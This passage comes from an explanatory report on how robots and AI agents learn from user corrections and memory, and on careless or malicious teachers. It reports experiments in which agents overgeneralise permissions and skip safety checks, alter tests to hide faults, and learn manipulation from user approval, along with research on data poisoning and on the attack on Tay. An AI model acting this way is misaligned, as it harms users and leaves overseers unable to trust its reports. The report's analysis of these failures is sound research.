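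|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Remove | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The researchers built these scenarios around FLEX's three edits, so systems that could make only one of them were bound to do poorly. The comparison with the system that rewrites in one go is fairer, because that system could have made any edit. FLEX did better than it, which suggests that asking the model one narrow question at a time helps.

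FLEX also did best in simulations with a series of five corrections, where the objects on the table changed between corrections. In one series, the user starts by mistakenly telling the robot to go near a bowl. A system that can only add features keeps the bowl as a feature permanently, but FLEX can remove it later. FLEX usually learned what the user wanted after one or two corrections and didn't get worse afterwards.

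Twelve people then typed their own corrections while watching a simulated arm. Compared with the system that only added features, they rated FLEX higher on performance, on understanding what they meant and on avoiding unintended consequences, but they didn't find it significantly easier to use. The participants weren't expressing their own preferences, because the researchers had decided in advance what the robot should avoid and showed everyone the ideal path. The researchers used the physical arm only afterwards, when they combined the participants' corrections with demonstrations by experts.

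In separate tests, the model made the wrong edit in 8.6% of attempts to add, 5.7% of attempts to generalise and 3.8% of attempts to remove. If these errors are independent, about one correction in six will lead to at least one wrong edit. Some of these errors won't affect the robot's path, and the user can correct others once they notice them. An error about an object that isn't on the table will stay hidden until somebody puts that object there.

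FLEX has two other weaknesses that matter for personal robots. It uses language only to decide which features matter, so if a user says "Stay even further away from the laptop", it ignores the request for more distance. It also relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but, according to *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. A good model could predict without being told that most people don't want coffee on their laptop, so a robot needs to learn from its user only the preferences that the model couldn't predict.

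### A verdict or a full correction

Users often tell the robot only "yes" or "no", without explaining what went wrong. The clearest measurement of how much less a system learns from this than from a full correction comes from a software agent, not a robot. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested a bank's customer-service agent on 97 tasks, with a simulated customer and four attempts at each task. The model's weights were frozen, and the agent could search about 700 policy documents.

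After each conversation, the agent wrote a short rule about what to do or avoid in that situation. In one version, the agent was told only whether the result was right or wrong. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Right-or-wrong verdict | 10.3% | not tested |
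| Full correction | 17.0% | 39.7% |

These averages include the first attempt at each task, before the agent had any feedback on it. By the fourth attempt, Mistral Large solved 23 of the 97 tasks with full corrections and 14 with verdicts alone. The difference was greatest for the 84 tasks that the agent never solved without memory. It solved 22 of them at least once after full corrections but only 5 after verdicts. After a verdict of "wrong", it had to find the right approach by luck. After a success, however, its next attempt at the same task succeeded more often with verdicts (88%) than with full corrections (65%).

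The feedback in this experiment was always accurate, and the agent met the same tasks repeatedly. There was little sign that lessons from one task helped with another. Even with rules from many other tasks, the agent did about as well on its first attempt at a new one as it did without memory. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory system. For these reasons, the exact gains wouldn't carry over to an office robot, which would also have to cope with misheard speech and objects that are hard to grip.

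Zeng and colleagues used a real robot, which learned from its own attempts and not from users. They gave it three trials at each of 12 tasks, such as sorting rubbish and moving bread with tongs. It succeeded in 2 of the 36 trials when the model had no record of its previous actions, in 19 when it had one, and in 23 when it also had a planning program and stored lessons. So most of the improvement came from a plain record of what the robot had tried, and the rise from 19 to 23 could easily be chance. On three of the tasks, removing the stored lessons cut successes from 7 of 9 to 3 of 9, which suggests the lessons helped, but the sample is very small.

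Each of these lessons includes the conditions under which it applies, the evidence for it and its known limits. If a lesson conflicts with what the cameras show, the system relies on the cameras. ARMAR-6's examples and CarryOn's profiles have no such fields. A note that records when and why somebody said something would be easier to check later, whether the teacher was the robot or Dana.

### Notes compared with retrained weights

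The systems differ in how quickly a lesson takes effect, how much teaching it needs and how far it spreads. The last row describes what usually happens when developers retrain a model's weights.

| Form of the lesson | Takes effect | Teaching needed | Who can read it | How to undo it | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected example (ARMAR-6) | At the next similar request | One correction, sometimes two | People who can read Python | Delete the transcript | Anyone who asks that robot for something similar |
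| User profile (CarryOn) | At the next request | One statement | The user | Edit or delete the line | One user, if the model keeps profiles apart |
| List of features (FLEX) | At the next plan | One or two corrections, plus demonstrations | Anyone can read the names, programmers the code | Remove the feature and recalculate the weights | Everyone whose tasks use that list |
| Retrained weights | After training and testing | Usually many examples | Nobody directly | Restore an earlier copy | Every robot that receives the new weights |

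A profile is the best choice in almost every way for storing something like Dana's usual drink. She can state her preference once, read what the robot saved and delete it. Retraining a network on her tea order would be slow and could change how the robot treats everyone else.

Tablan and colleagues list the main drawbacks of changing weights. Developers need equipment for training, the new training may damage abilities the model already had (known as catastrophic forgetting), and every update needs a fresh round of safety tests. Notes avoid the first two problems. It is less clear whether they avoid the third, because a note, though only a text file, can change what a robot does just as much as new weights can, as ARMAR-6's extra speed on the wrong route showed.

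Notes also take up space in the prompt, and irrelevant ones can worsen the model's output. When Bärmann and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 all the examples instead of selecting relevant ones, the collection eventually exceeded the model's input limit, and final success on the hardest tests fell from 85.0% to 56.7%. A robot with many notes therefore needs a good way to search or prune them, though either method can leave out a note the robot needs.

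Text can still be used after the model is replaced. In Tablan and colleagues' software experiment, Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts with rules written by Claude Sonnet 5, a higher rate than with its own rules. Sonnet also improved with Mistral's rules, from 24.8% to 31.4%. An owner who replaces the model in a home robot might similarly keep the household's profiles. However, the new model could interpret an old note differently, so it would be sensible to test the important notes again.

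Whether other robots can use a robot's notes depends on what the notes contain. A robot of any make could use the note "vegetarian", but ARMAR-6's transcripts contain commands and object names from one particular system, so they would need to be translated for another robot. A company could copy a profile or a general rule to its whole fleet in seconds, along with any mistakes in it.

Robots can't learn some skills from notes. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, the robot never managed to fold a towel or sweep, whatever records and lessons it had. CarryOn's profiles determine what goes into a sandwich, but the researchers first had to train the VLA's weights on the movements. Telling Dana's robot again that the blue mug is hers won't help if the robot can't pick it up.

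## Careless and malicious users as teachers

A user can give a robot a false location for the Director's office in a single sentence. Thomason and colleagues could exclude the 17 people who failed a simple question in their web experiment, but a robot at work has to learn from whoever stops to talk to it. Some of these people will be careless and a few may lie, and a remedy that works well against carelessness may do nothing against lies.

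### Mistakes, lazy answers and lies

Suppose the office robot is checking whether the Director's office is room 3418, which it is, and asks several people on Dana's floor. Ellen mishears the number and says no. This is a random error, because Ellen usually gets such things right and her mistakes don't favour any particular answer. Bob says yes, as he does to everything the robot asks, so that it will go away. This is lazy teaching, because his answer doesn't depend on the question, even though it happens to be correct this time. The last case is deliberate false teaching, in which two other colleagues have agreed to say no because they want to see the robot deliver the Director's post to the wrong room.

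Random errors tend to average out when a robot asks several people. If each person is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently, a majority of three people will be right 90% of the time, a majority of five 94% and a majority of nine 98%. Coordinated lies can undo this benefit. If four of the nine people agree to give the same wrong answer, the majority is right only when all five of the others are, which happens 33% of the time. If honest users are right 80% of the time and liars make up more than 37.5% of the group, fewer than half of the answers will be correct on average, so asking more people makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

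A lazy user who answers at random adds noise that other people's answers will eventually outweigh, but one who always says yes reinforces the robot's existing guesses. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) describes similar habits among people who label data online, such as giving every item the most common label, or answering the first few questions carefully and the rest at random.

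Jagabathula and colleagues proved that screening out unreliable users by ignoring anyone who always gives the same answer can misjudge almost everybody. If "yes" is usually correct, honest people will also say yes nearly every time. An office robot that guesses well therefore can't tell from a run of yeses whether Bob is listening. It could occasionally ask him a question when it knows the answer is no, but this would annoy people who were paying attention.

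It also matters which questions people get wrong. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) concerns robots that learn from a teacher's choices between two movements, and it includes two kinds of simulated careless teacher. If the movements have true scores a and b, the first teacher prefers the one with score a with probability

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

When one movement scores 5 points higher than the other, the first teacher chooses correctly 99% of the time, but when the gap is only half a point, it does so 62% of the time. Most of its mistakes are therefore between movements that are almost equally good. For the second teacher, the researchers flipped 10% or 15% of the correct answers, so it was as likely to be wrong about an easy choice as a hard one. No consistent set of preferences could explain all of its answers.

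Real carelessness may also be limited to one part of a task. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on methods that identify which features of a task a person has taught well and which they have left unclear. The robot then asks the person to choose between movements that differ in the unclear features. This should help when the teacher is hurried, but a malicious teacher can answer the follow-up question falsely too.

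### Microsoft's Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" exploited a vulnerability within 24 hours, and Tay posted offensive messages. Microsoft took Tay offline and apologised.

Microsoft had built filters and tested Tay under stress and with varied groups of users. It also ran a chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with some 40 million users. None of this prepared it for the attack. The case is good evidence that a small organised group can get past precautions against ordinary misuse. But Microsoft didn't explain the vulnerability in its statement, so the case doesn't establish how much Tay had learned from the attackers and how much it was simply repeating.

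### Judging messages, users or both

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested several remedies under controlled conditions in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They trained a text classifier, a program that labels chat messages as safe or harmful. They assigned real messages from an earlier collection to imaginary users. Crowdworkers had deliberately made about half of these messages hard to classify. Each training set contained 200 labelled messages, about ten from each of about 20 users. Half of the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and the other half were "trolls", all of the same kind.

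The researchers tried to remove bad labels before training. To check a label, their software trained a model on other parts of the data and compared the model's prediction with the user's label. One filter removed every message whose label differed from the prediction. Another removed all the messages of any user whose labels differed too often. A third removed the users whose labels differed most often, then removed any remaining messages whose labels differed from the prediction. The table gives the classifier's error rate on correctly labelled test messages.

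| What the other half of the users did | No filter | Filter messages | Filter users | Filter both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled correctly (helpers only) | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Flipped 80% of their labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% |
| Flipped 80% of their labels, on hard messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% |
| Chose 80% of their labels at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% |
| Marked everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
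| Marked everything harmful | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% |
| Sent only hard, harmful messages and marked them safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% |

When labels were random, filtering messages worked as well as filtering both messages and users. When users marked everything safe or everything harmful, neither filter helped much alone, but combining them halved the error. This supports the idea that random and systematic errors need different remedies.

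The filters worked despite so many trolls because most of the labels were still correct. If half of the users flip 80% of their labels, 40% of all labels are wrong, so a model trained on the data still tends to predict the correct label. When Ju and colleagues made half of all labels wrong, the unfiltered classifier did no better than chance.

Filtering also removes good data. When users flipped their labels, the combined filter found 83% of the bad messages, but only 54% of the messages it removed were bad. Even perfect removal left an error rate of 8%, compared with 4% with helpers only, because the classifier had less to learn from. Such losses matter less to a company with millions of conversations than to an office robot that has had 35 successful ones.

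The most worrying result is in the last row, where trolls who sent only hard, harmful messages marked as safe did more damage when the filters were on. Ju and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because nobody had labelled any messages of that kind correctly. The model used to check the labels therefore had no examples that could expose the false ones. But one result is hard to explain this way. According to their figures, the filter on users removed 63% of the trolls' messages in this test and nobody else's. The remaining data were cleaner, yet the error rate rose from 21% to 38%.

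### A trust score for two people

Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method, which keeps a user's good messages even if others look bad. It gives each message x a trust score:

score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g(the user's other messages)

Here f is the probability that the model assigns to the label the user chose, and g is the average of f over that user's other messages. This α is unrelated to the α in the Texas robot's belief state. The software removes messages whose score is below a threshold.

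Suppose Ellen and Bob both mark the same borderline message as safe, and the model gives "safe" a probability of 0.4. Ellen's other labels have an average f of 0.9, while Bob's average is 0.2. With α at 0.5, the scores are

Ellen: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65

Bob: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.30

If the threshold is 0.5, the software keeps Ellen's label and removes Bob's, although the labels are identical. With α at 1, the score ignores the user's record, so both labels get 0.4 and the software removes both. (The paper gives α = 0 for this case, which contradicts its own formula.)

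A good record can also lead the software to keep a false label. If Ellen marks an obviously harmful message as safe and f is only 0.15, her score is still 0.075 + 0.45 = 0.525, and the software keeps the label. Someone could give accurate answers to earn trust and later submit a label they know is false.

In the main experiment, this method reduced the error from 31% to 15% when users flipped labels, and from 16% to 9% when they labelled at random. It helped much less when users marked everything safe or everything harmful. When trolls sent only harmful messages and marked them as safe, it raised the error from 21% to 30%.

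Ju and colleagues also looked at real conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had opened to the public. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the sampled user messages to be of poor quality, for instance because they were off topic, nonsensical or rude. They considered 42% of these, or about 13% of all the sampled messages, rude or inappropriate, though a rude message may still teach a chatbot something correct. In 527 messages from 81 conversations, the trust score was more accurate at detecting bad messages than judging each message alone. But the researchers didn't train a chatbot on the remaining messages, so this doesn't show that filtering would have helped it learn better.

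All of these tests also used a single round of training. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* leaves open whether errors would build up or correct themselves if a system kept learning from its users.

The trust score needs a model that can predict the right answer from other people's data. This is reasonable when 20 users are labelling the same sort of message, but much less so when a robot is learning that Bob keeps his charger in his gym bag, because nothing anyone else has told it would predict that. Such a method could give the lowest scores to the facts the robot most needs to learn from its users.

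### What a few trusted answers can do

The filters above depend on most labels being right. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) studies what a program can learn when most of its data may be false.

If no more than half of the data are honest, the data alone may not identify the right answer. Suppose five people tell the robot that "the planner" means the calendar and five say it means the stapler. The robot would receive the same answers whichever group was lying. But it can still draw up a short list of possible meanings. If at least a fifth of its teachers are honest and agree with one another, the list needs at most five meanings, because no more than five separate groups can be that large. More generally, if the honest share is h, the list needs about 1/h meanings.

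A small amount of trusted information can then identify the right answer. The number of checks needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so doubling the list adds a roughly constant number of checks. For some problems, a single verified example is enough. In the office, somebody who knows what the planner is could settle the question at once, however many people had given joke answers.

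Charikar and colleagues explain why liars can't easily defeat this approach. False data that closely resemble the honest data can't shift the answer very far, while false data that differ a lot form a group of their own, which the program can separate from the rest.

An earlier paper, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, calculated how much work this takes when many people rate items and a manager wants to find the best ones. The manager personally rates a few items and uses those ratings to decide which group of raters to believe. The number of ratings required from the manager doesn't grow with the number of raters. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the proof requires

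ratings per person: 1 / (β h³ ε⁴)

ratings by the manager: 1 / (β ε²)

where β is the share of items that the manager wants to select and ε is the loss of quality that the manager will accept. If the honest share h halves, each person must rate eight times as many items, but the manager's work hardly changes. If ε halves, each person needs to do 16 times as much work and the manager four times as much. The trusted part of the work stays small, but the untrusted people have to supply a lot of data, which a robot's users are unlikely to do.

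The proof also assumes that honest people make independent mistakes and roughly agree with the manager. Dana and Ellen are both honest, but they mean different things by "a clean mug". If the manager shared Dana's standards, this method would discount Ellen's answers along with the liars'.

Trusted examples also have to cover the right cases. *SAGE* (2026) describes a way to use a small set of verified images to clean training data for image classifiers. In one test with 100 kinds of image, accuracy rose from 52% with 22 verified images, which covered only about a fifth of the kinds, to 64% with 100 images and 74% with 200. But it fell to 69% with 500, so coverage isn't the whole explanation. If the same is true of robots, a dozen verified facts about rooms would be of little use for checking a lesson about medicine.

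### When there are only a few teachers

A home robot may have two to five regular teachers, and many facts about the home are known to only one of them. If two children in a family of four teach the robot to call the dog "Grandma" as a joke, it has no honest majority to rely on.

Jagabathula and colleagues' reputation scores illustrate the difficulty. In one version, each question has two possible answers, and the people who give the same answer split one penalty point equally. If four people say that the Director is in room 3418 and one says she isn't, each of the four gets a penalty of 0.25 and the fifth gets 1. Anyone who collects high penalties over many questions looks unreliable. On five real datasets from online workers, using this method or a related one to remove up to ten workers made standard ways of combining answers 9.8% more accurate on average.

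In the family of four, each child and each parent would get a penalty of 0.5, so the scores would not distinguish the children from the parents. The method assumes that most people are honest. Jagabathula and colleagues also proved that a group of clever liars can look identical to an equal number of honest people, so the software can only guess which group is honest.

The robot could instead try different teachers and learn which to follow. According to *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025), learning agents consistently preferred teachers whose advice brought low but steady rewards to those whose advice brought much higher but less predictable ones. This bias might be sensible in a robot that handles hot drinks. However, a consistent teacher can still be wrong or lying.

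Guests are harder to judge than residents, because a robot has no record of what they have taught it before. A first-time visitor has no other messages for g to average in the trust score, so the software would have to start with a default value, which would be too generous to a prankster or too strict to a visiting nurse. A child who tells the robot that the sofa is a ship may not be lying in any ordinary sense. It would be unfair to count the remark against her, but the robot should not store it as a fact.

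A robot that hears "put the bottles in the oven" on television may treat this as an instruction, even though no one is teaching it. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recognising words from deciding whether the speaker was addressing the device. Better speech recognition won't solve this problem and may make it worse, because the robot will hear the television more clearly.

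### Recognising the speaker

A robot that knows who is speaking can at least ignore a guest who tries to change Dana's usual order. *Homebot* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes home-assistant software, not a robot, that identifies speakers by voice. The software turns part of a person's speech into a list of numbers and compares it with samples from household members. If the best match is close enough, it attaches that person's name to the request. Otherwise, it labels the speaker a guest. Ye and colleagues plan to use these labels to keep separate long-term memories for each person, but the current version only passes the labels to the language model with the request.

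A household that used this software would need to choose the threshold carefully. The software may mistake a visitor for Dana if the threshold is too low, or treat Dana as a guest when she has a cold if it is too high.

*Human-Inspired Context-Selective Multimodal Memory for Social Robots* (2026) describes a robot that compares a person's name and face with its records. It scores the similarity of two names from 0 to 1, based on how many letters would have to change. A score above 0.8 confirms the name, and the robot asks a question if the score is between 0.6 and 0.8. "Dana" and "Dina" score 0.75, so the robot would ask. But "Daniel" and "Daniela" score above 0.8, so the robot would have to rely on the two people's faces to keep their memories separate. The robot uses personal memory only after someone has volunteered their name, and it can delete their records on request.

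The software that Hu and colleagues built for household teaching avoids the identification problem by taking the user's identity from the session. It also stores the source of each statement, which is useful if the person speaking is the session's user. If Ellen borrows Dana's smart glasses, the software will presumably record Ellen's remarks as Dana's.

Recognising a voice is evidence of who spoke, but even perfect identification wouldn't establish what that person may do. Xu and colleagues make this point about voice systems in general. They also note that one person's information can leak into another's conversation on a shared device unless the designers prevent it. They found no evaluation of spoken systems that tested refused, outdated, unclear and withdrawn permissions together and measured both unsafe actions and correct refusals.

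*LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for home robots, tests whether a robot treats people differently depending on who they are. For example, the robot shouldn't give a delivery person a tour of the house, information about the residents or any household items. It must also keep a resident's secret from the person it concerns if the resident wants that. These rules cover what a robot does for people and tells them, and a robot that learns would need similar rules about what it accepts from them.

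### Who may teach what

Roboticists worked on authority well before robots had language models. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, gave a small humanoid robot rules for deciding when to refuse a command. One of them, slightly simplified, is

`wants(person, goal) ∧ supervisor(person, robot) ∧ ¬reserved(goal) ⇒ obliged(robot, goal)`

A supervisor can give the robot ordinary goals, but only an administrator can give it reserved ones. In one demonstration, the robot refused a command because the speaker lacked the right role. Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022) add in *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* that a robot should explain such a refusal, which would also help an honest user find the right person to ask.

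The same rules could cover learning if designers treated "remember that the Director has moved" as a goal that only some people may set. Briggs and Scheutz mention the question of whom a robot can learn from but do not answer it.

In another of their demonstrations, a person told the robot to walk forward when there was nothing ahead to support it, and the robot refused because it could fall. The person said, "I will catch you." The robot accepted this and walked forward when told to again. It had stored one spoken promise as an exception to a safety rule. The published rules don't specify who may supply such an exception, and the robot had no way to check that the promise was sincere.

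Giving one person full authority isn't safe either. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) examines how people react when a family healthcare robot contradicts their memory. It warns that relatives may change the robot's settings without the user noticing, and that some users may follow the robot's suggestions even if they know about the change. A malicious member of the household could use the robot to control or harm someone, and that member could be the person who set it up and has the most authority over it.

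Authority should therefore depend on the lesson as well as the teacher. In Dana's office, it might look like this:

| Lesson | Who could teach it | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ellen takes her tea in the blue mug | Ellen | Someone else speaks in her name |
| Nate works on this floor | Anyone, if the staff directory agrees | The directory is out of date |
| "The planner" means the wall calendar | People who use it, with a check by the office manager | The manager doesn't know the local meaning |
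| Bob needs a particular medicine | Bob, together with a nurse or pharmacist | Either may be mistaken |

This arrangement relies on trusted sources instead of majorities, so it can work with very few teachers, but it is slower than believing everyone. It also gives the office manager, the directory and the pharmacist a good deal of influence, so their errors would spread further than Bob's.

A robot doesn't have to choose between believing a statement and ignoring it. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, distinguish permission to store information from the authority that information has over later decisions. They are writing mainly about software agents, but the distinction would suit a robot too. If a guest mentions that the Director has moved, the robot could save this as "a guest said so on Tuesday" and keep delivering to room 3418 until somebody with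 better knowledge confirms the move. (How to test a lesson before the robot acts on it is a subject of its own.)

For this to work, the record has to include its source. Xu and colleagues recommend that each memory entry record whom it concerns, where it came from, when it applied and how it has changed since. A program that summarizes a month of conversations as "The Director is in 3500" may omit that only a guest ever said so.

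### Corrupted training data and corrupted memory

Recent experiments on language models suggest that a large amount of good data may not dilute a small amount of bad data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the success of planted examples depended on their number, not their share of the training data. Larger models had seen far more clean text, but this didn't protect them. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean examples can sometimes strengthen the effect of planted ones, both in language models and in a small image classifier.

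These results are consistent with the arithmetic of voting, because a vote averages many answers to one question, while a planted example can teach a model a special case that the clean data don't cover. Nobody in those experiments taught a robot by talking to it, so we can't tell from them how many false lessons an office robot could absorb. But they suggest that a company that retrains its whole fleet on users' conversations shouldn't assume that a small share of malicious users is harmless.

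For robots that keep notes instead of retraining, the corresponding danger is a false memory. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a review of more than 500 papers, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) list corrupted memory among the risks for robots and other physical agents that remember past experience. They expect it to cause repeated unsafe behaviour and a long-term loss of reliability. A robot that has stored a false instruction can make the same mistake every day, not just once as it would after misunderstanding a single request. However, many of the reviewed papers concern software models, and the list of risks doesn't show how often such failures happen in real homes.

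Chen and colleagues coded 683 papers on agents that change through experience, and found far more about keeping bad information out, or limiting its immediate effects, than about repairing the damage afterwards. Repair is also harder to demonstrate. A single success shows that an attack works, but a repair has to reach every place from which the false information could still influence a decision. If the office robot has learned that the Director sits in the broom cupboard, deleting the note may leave the same error in a summary, a saved example or a delivery it has already planned. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on whether these remaining errors stay harmless once a system starts learning again.

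## Well-meant instructions that are applied too widely

A stored instruction can do harm even if the person who gave it was honest and the robot understood every word. Suppose Ellen is clearing up after the Friday team lunch and tells the office robot, "Throw the leftovers out, no need to ask." The robot does so and saves the note "Throw leftovers out without asking." On Tuesday, it throws out half a curry that Nate had left in the fridge for his dinner.

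The protections against careless and malicious teachers wouldn't have helped Nate. Ellen was entitled to clear up her own team's lunch, her colleagues would have agreed with her, and the note contains nothing suspicious. But the note leaves out the scope of her instruction, the situations in which Ellen meant it to apply.

### How an instruction loses its limits

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In write-time overgeneralisation, the note covers more than the user's instruction did, as in Nate's case. In read-time overgeneralisation, the note is accurate, but the model acts on it in situations it doesn't cover. For example, a robot with a note that mentions the Friday team lunch might find sandwiches after a Wednesday client meeting and infer that people here don't want to be asked about food.

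A robot that keeps the whole conversation instead of a note can apply an instruction too widely only when it reads the conversation back, because a transcript can't be broader than what the user said. ARMAR-6 seems to have made this kind of mistake when it learned to drive faster on one route and then sped up on another.

Liang and colleagues use a minimal example to show how much damage a missing condition can do. Applied to the leftovers, it compares two notes:

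`full note = (throw out without asking, after the Friday team lunch)`

`short note = (throw out without asking, any situation)`

The example assumes that acting without asking is right in the original situation and harmful everywhere else. A robot that follows the full note exactly never does harm. If it follows the short note, the share of its actions that are harmful is

P(the situation is not the Friday team lunch)

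Suppose the robot finds uneaten food 20 times a month, including four times after the Friday lunch. With the full note, it acts without asking four times and asks the other 16 times. With the short note, it never asks, and 16 of its 20 actions, or 80%, are harmful. In a real office, some of that other food would be rubbish too. If half of it were, the harmful share would be 40%.

Every Friday the robot still does what Ellen wanted, so she has no reason to suspect the note is wrong. If the robot worked only on Fridays, the short note would do no harm until somebody changed its schedule.

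### From small chores to serious decisions

Liang and colleagues tested whether this happens with AI agents that work on computers. They gave each agent 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked the user to confirm, the user replied with one of six phrases, such as "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. With 20 chores and six phrases, each model had 120 note-writing sessions.

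In a new session, the software loaded the note and gave the agent one of 300 simulated tasks, half from everyday life and half from coding. A model judge rated the stakes of these tasks at a median of 9 out of 10, compared with 2 for the chores. In 200 of the tasks, the agent could discover a reason to consult the user before acting. In the other 100, no user was available, but an optional check would have revealed the problem. The researchers counted an action as unsafe if the agent took it without the necessary question or check.

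Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 did this less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet did it 66% to 81% of the time and Opus 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. The users had only asked the agents to stop requesting confirmation, but the notes also made them skip checks that wouldn't have disturbed anybody.

In one task, a user asked the agent to cancel a woman's care visit because her family would be there that day. Her record listed eye drops among the visit's tasks and showed no training for her son. Sonnet 4.6 raised this with the user in all ten attempts without memory. When its memory contained a note from a session about deleting test results, it cancelled the visit without comment in all ten attempts.

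The table shows the share of unsafe actions in the 100 everyday tasks that required asking the user a question. "Transcript" means the agent received the original conversation instead of its own note.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
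| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

Raw transcripts usually did less harm than notes, but they weren't safe. With Opus 4.8, they did about as much harm as notes. When Sonnet 4.6 had to apply a batch of decisions that somebody had already reviewed, one of them harmful, it acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either transcripts or notes.

Another model compared 599 of the notes with the instructions behind them, using a scale from 0 (permission for one action on one occasion) to 4 (general permission, including for irreversible actions that affect other people). It rated 93% of the notes as broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average. On this scale, Ellen's remark would be near the bottom, and a note such as "Ellen doesn't want to be asked before things are thrown away" would be near the top. (How broad a note looked was a poor guide to how much harm it did, which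 matters for testing.)

The experiment may exaggerate how often agents broaden an instruction by themselves. The software prompted them to write a note about the user that would help in future sessions, which encourages general statements. "You don't need to keep asking me" also sounds more like a lasting preference than "go ahead" does. But in a separate test, users said only "you should prioritize speed here", and just 32 of the 575 resulting notes limited this to the current task. Even a lasting dislike of questions about old files is a poor reason to cancel somebody's eye drops without asking. The agents also had an instruction to be careful with risky or irreversible actions, but they often followed their notes instead.

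Agents can apply a correct procedure too widely, just as they can a permission. In another experiment, agents spent ten sessions repairing out-of-date software tests, which was correct because the code was fine. They then faced new cases where the code was broken and the test was right. With its notes, Sonnet 4.6 altered the test to hide the fault in 78% of attempts, compared with 11% without memory. A robot that had often been right to ignore a dirty sensor might also ignore a clean one, but nobody has tested this.

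None of these experiments used a robot. The researchers scripted the conversations and chose later tasks outside the scope of the notes, so the percentages don't show how often the problem occurs in normal use. The software loaded one note automatically, whereas a robot with years of notes would have to search them. Five of the six models were from Anthropic. The sixth, GPT-5.6, wrote narrower notes, but they still increased its unsafe actions. Claude Fable 5 was much less affected than the others, so the problem may be smaller in some newer models.

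Liang and colleagues tested no remedy designed to keep a note within its scope. The closest test, in their appendix, examined whether a note does less harm among unrelated facts about the user, such as an interest in gardening. In the main comparisons, adding such facts changed the rate of unsafe actions by at most five percentage points. Longer profiles cut Sonnet 4.6's rate from 80% to 53%, mainly because it wrote fewer standing rules, but the rules it did write were as harmful as before.

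The appendix proposes three other remedies without testing them. Developers could train models to record the task, the occasion and the person who gave permission. The software around the model could ask the user before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action. Models could also learn to treat remembered preferences as evidence instead of orders when much is at stake.

### A household routine with its cause missing

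The nearest evidence about robots comes from simulated homes. In *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, Wang and Srivastava (2026) had a robot look for objects in households where one resident fell ill for ten days, recovered and later fell ill again. During the illness, a glass that normally stayed in the kitchen was more likely to be on a bedside table, but nobody told the robot about the illness. Some versions of the robot kept written summaries, which a language model revised every night, and others kept the full history of where they had seen each object.

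A week after the first recovery, the systems that wrote summaries held 426 notes placing objects, such as the glass by the bed, in the rooms they had been moved to because of the illness. Most of these notes included a time of day or the word "always", and none recorded that anyone had been ill.

This mattered when the illness returned. With one system that relied on summaries, the share of searches in which the robot's first choice of room was correct fell by 51 percentage points on the first day of the first illness and by 48 points on the first day of the second. The robot had hardly benefited from its experience. With a system that read the full history, the falls were 47 and 25 points. This comparison covers only three households, so the exact figures are uncertain.

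The robot had to work out the cause for itself, which is harder than remembering a condition that somebody has stated. But when the researchers told one system about the illness, a later nightly revision removed the cause in seven of eight runs. A note that starts with the right scope can therefore lose it when software revises the memory. In this study, the robot took longer to find a glass. The same error in an instruction about throwing things away could do much more harm.

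### Learning to please

Ellen's robot started from something she had asked for, but a system that learns from approval can go wrong without any instruction, because it learns to do whatever earns a good rating.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on approval from simulated users. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the chatbot's answers the equivalent of a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected ratings on new conversations, and repeated the process.

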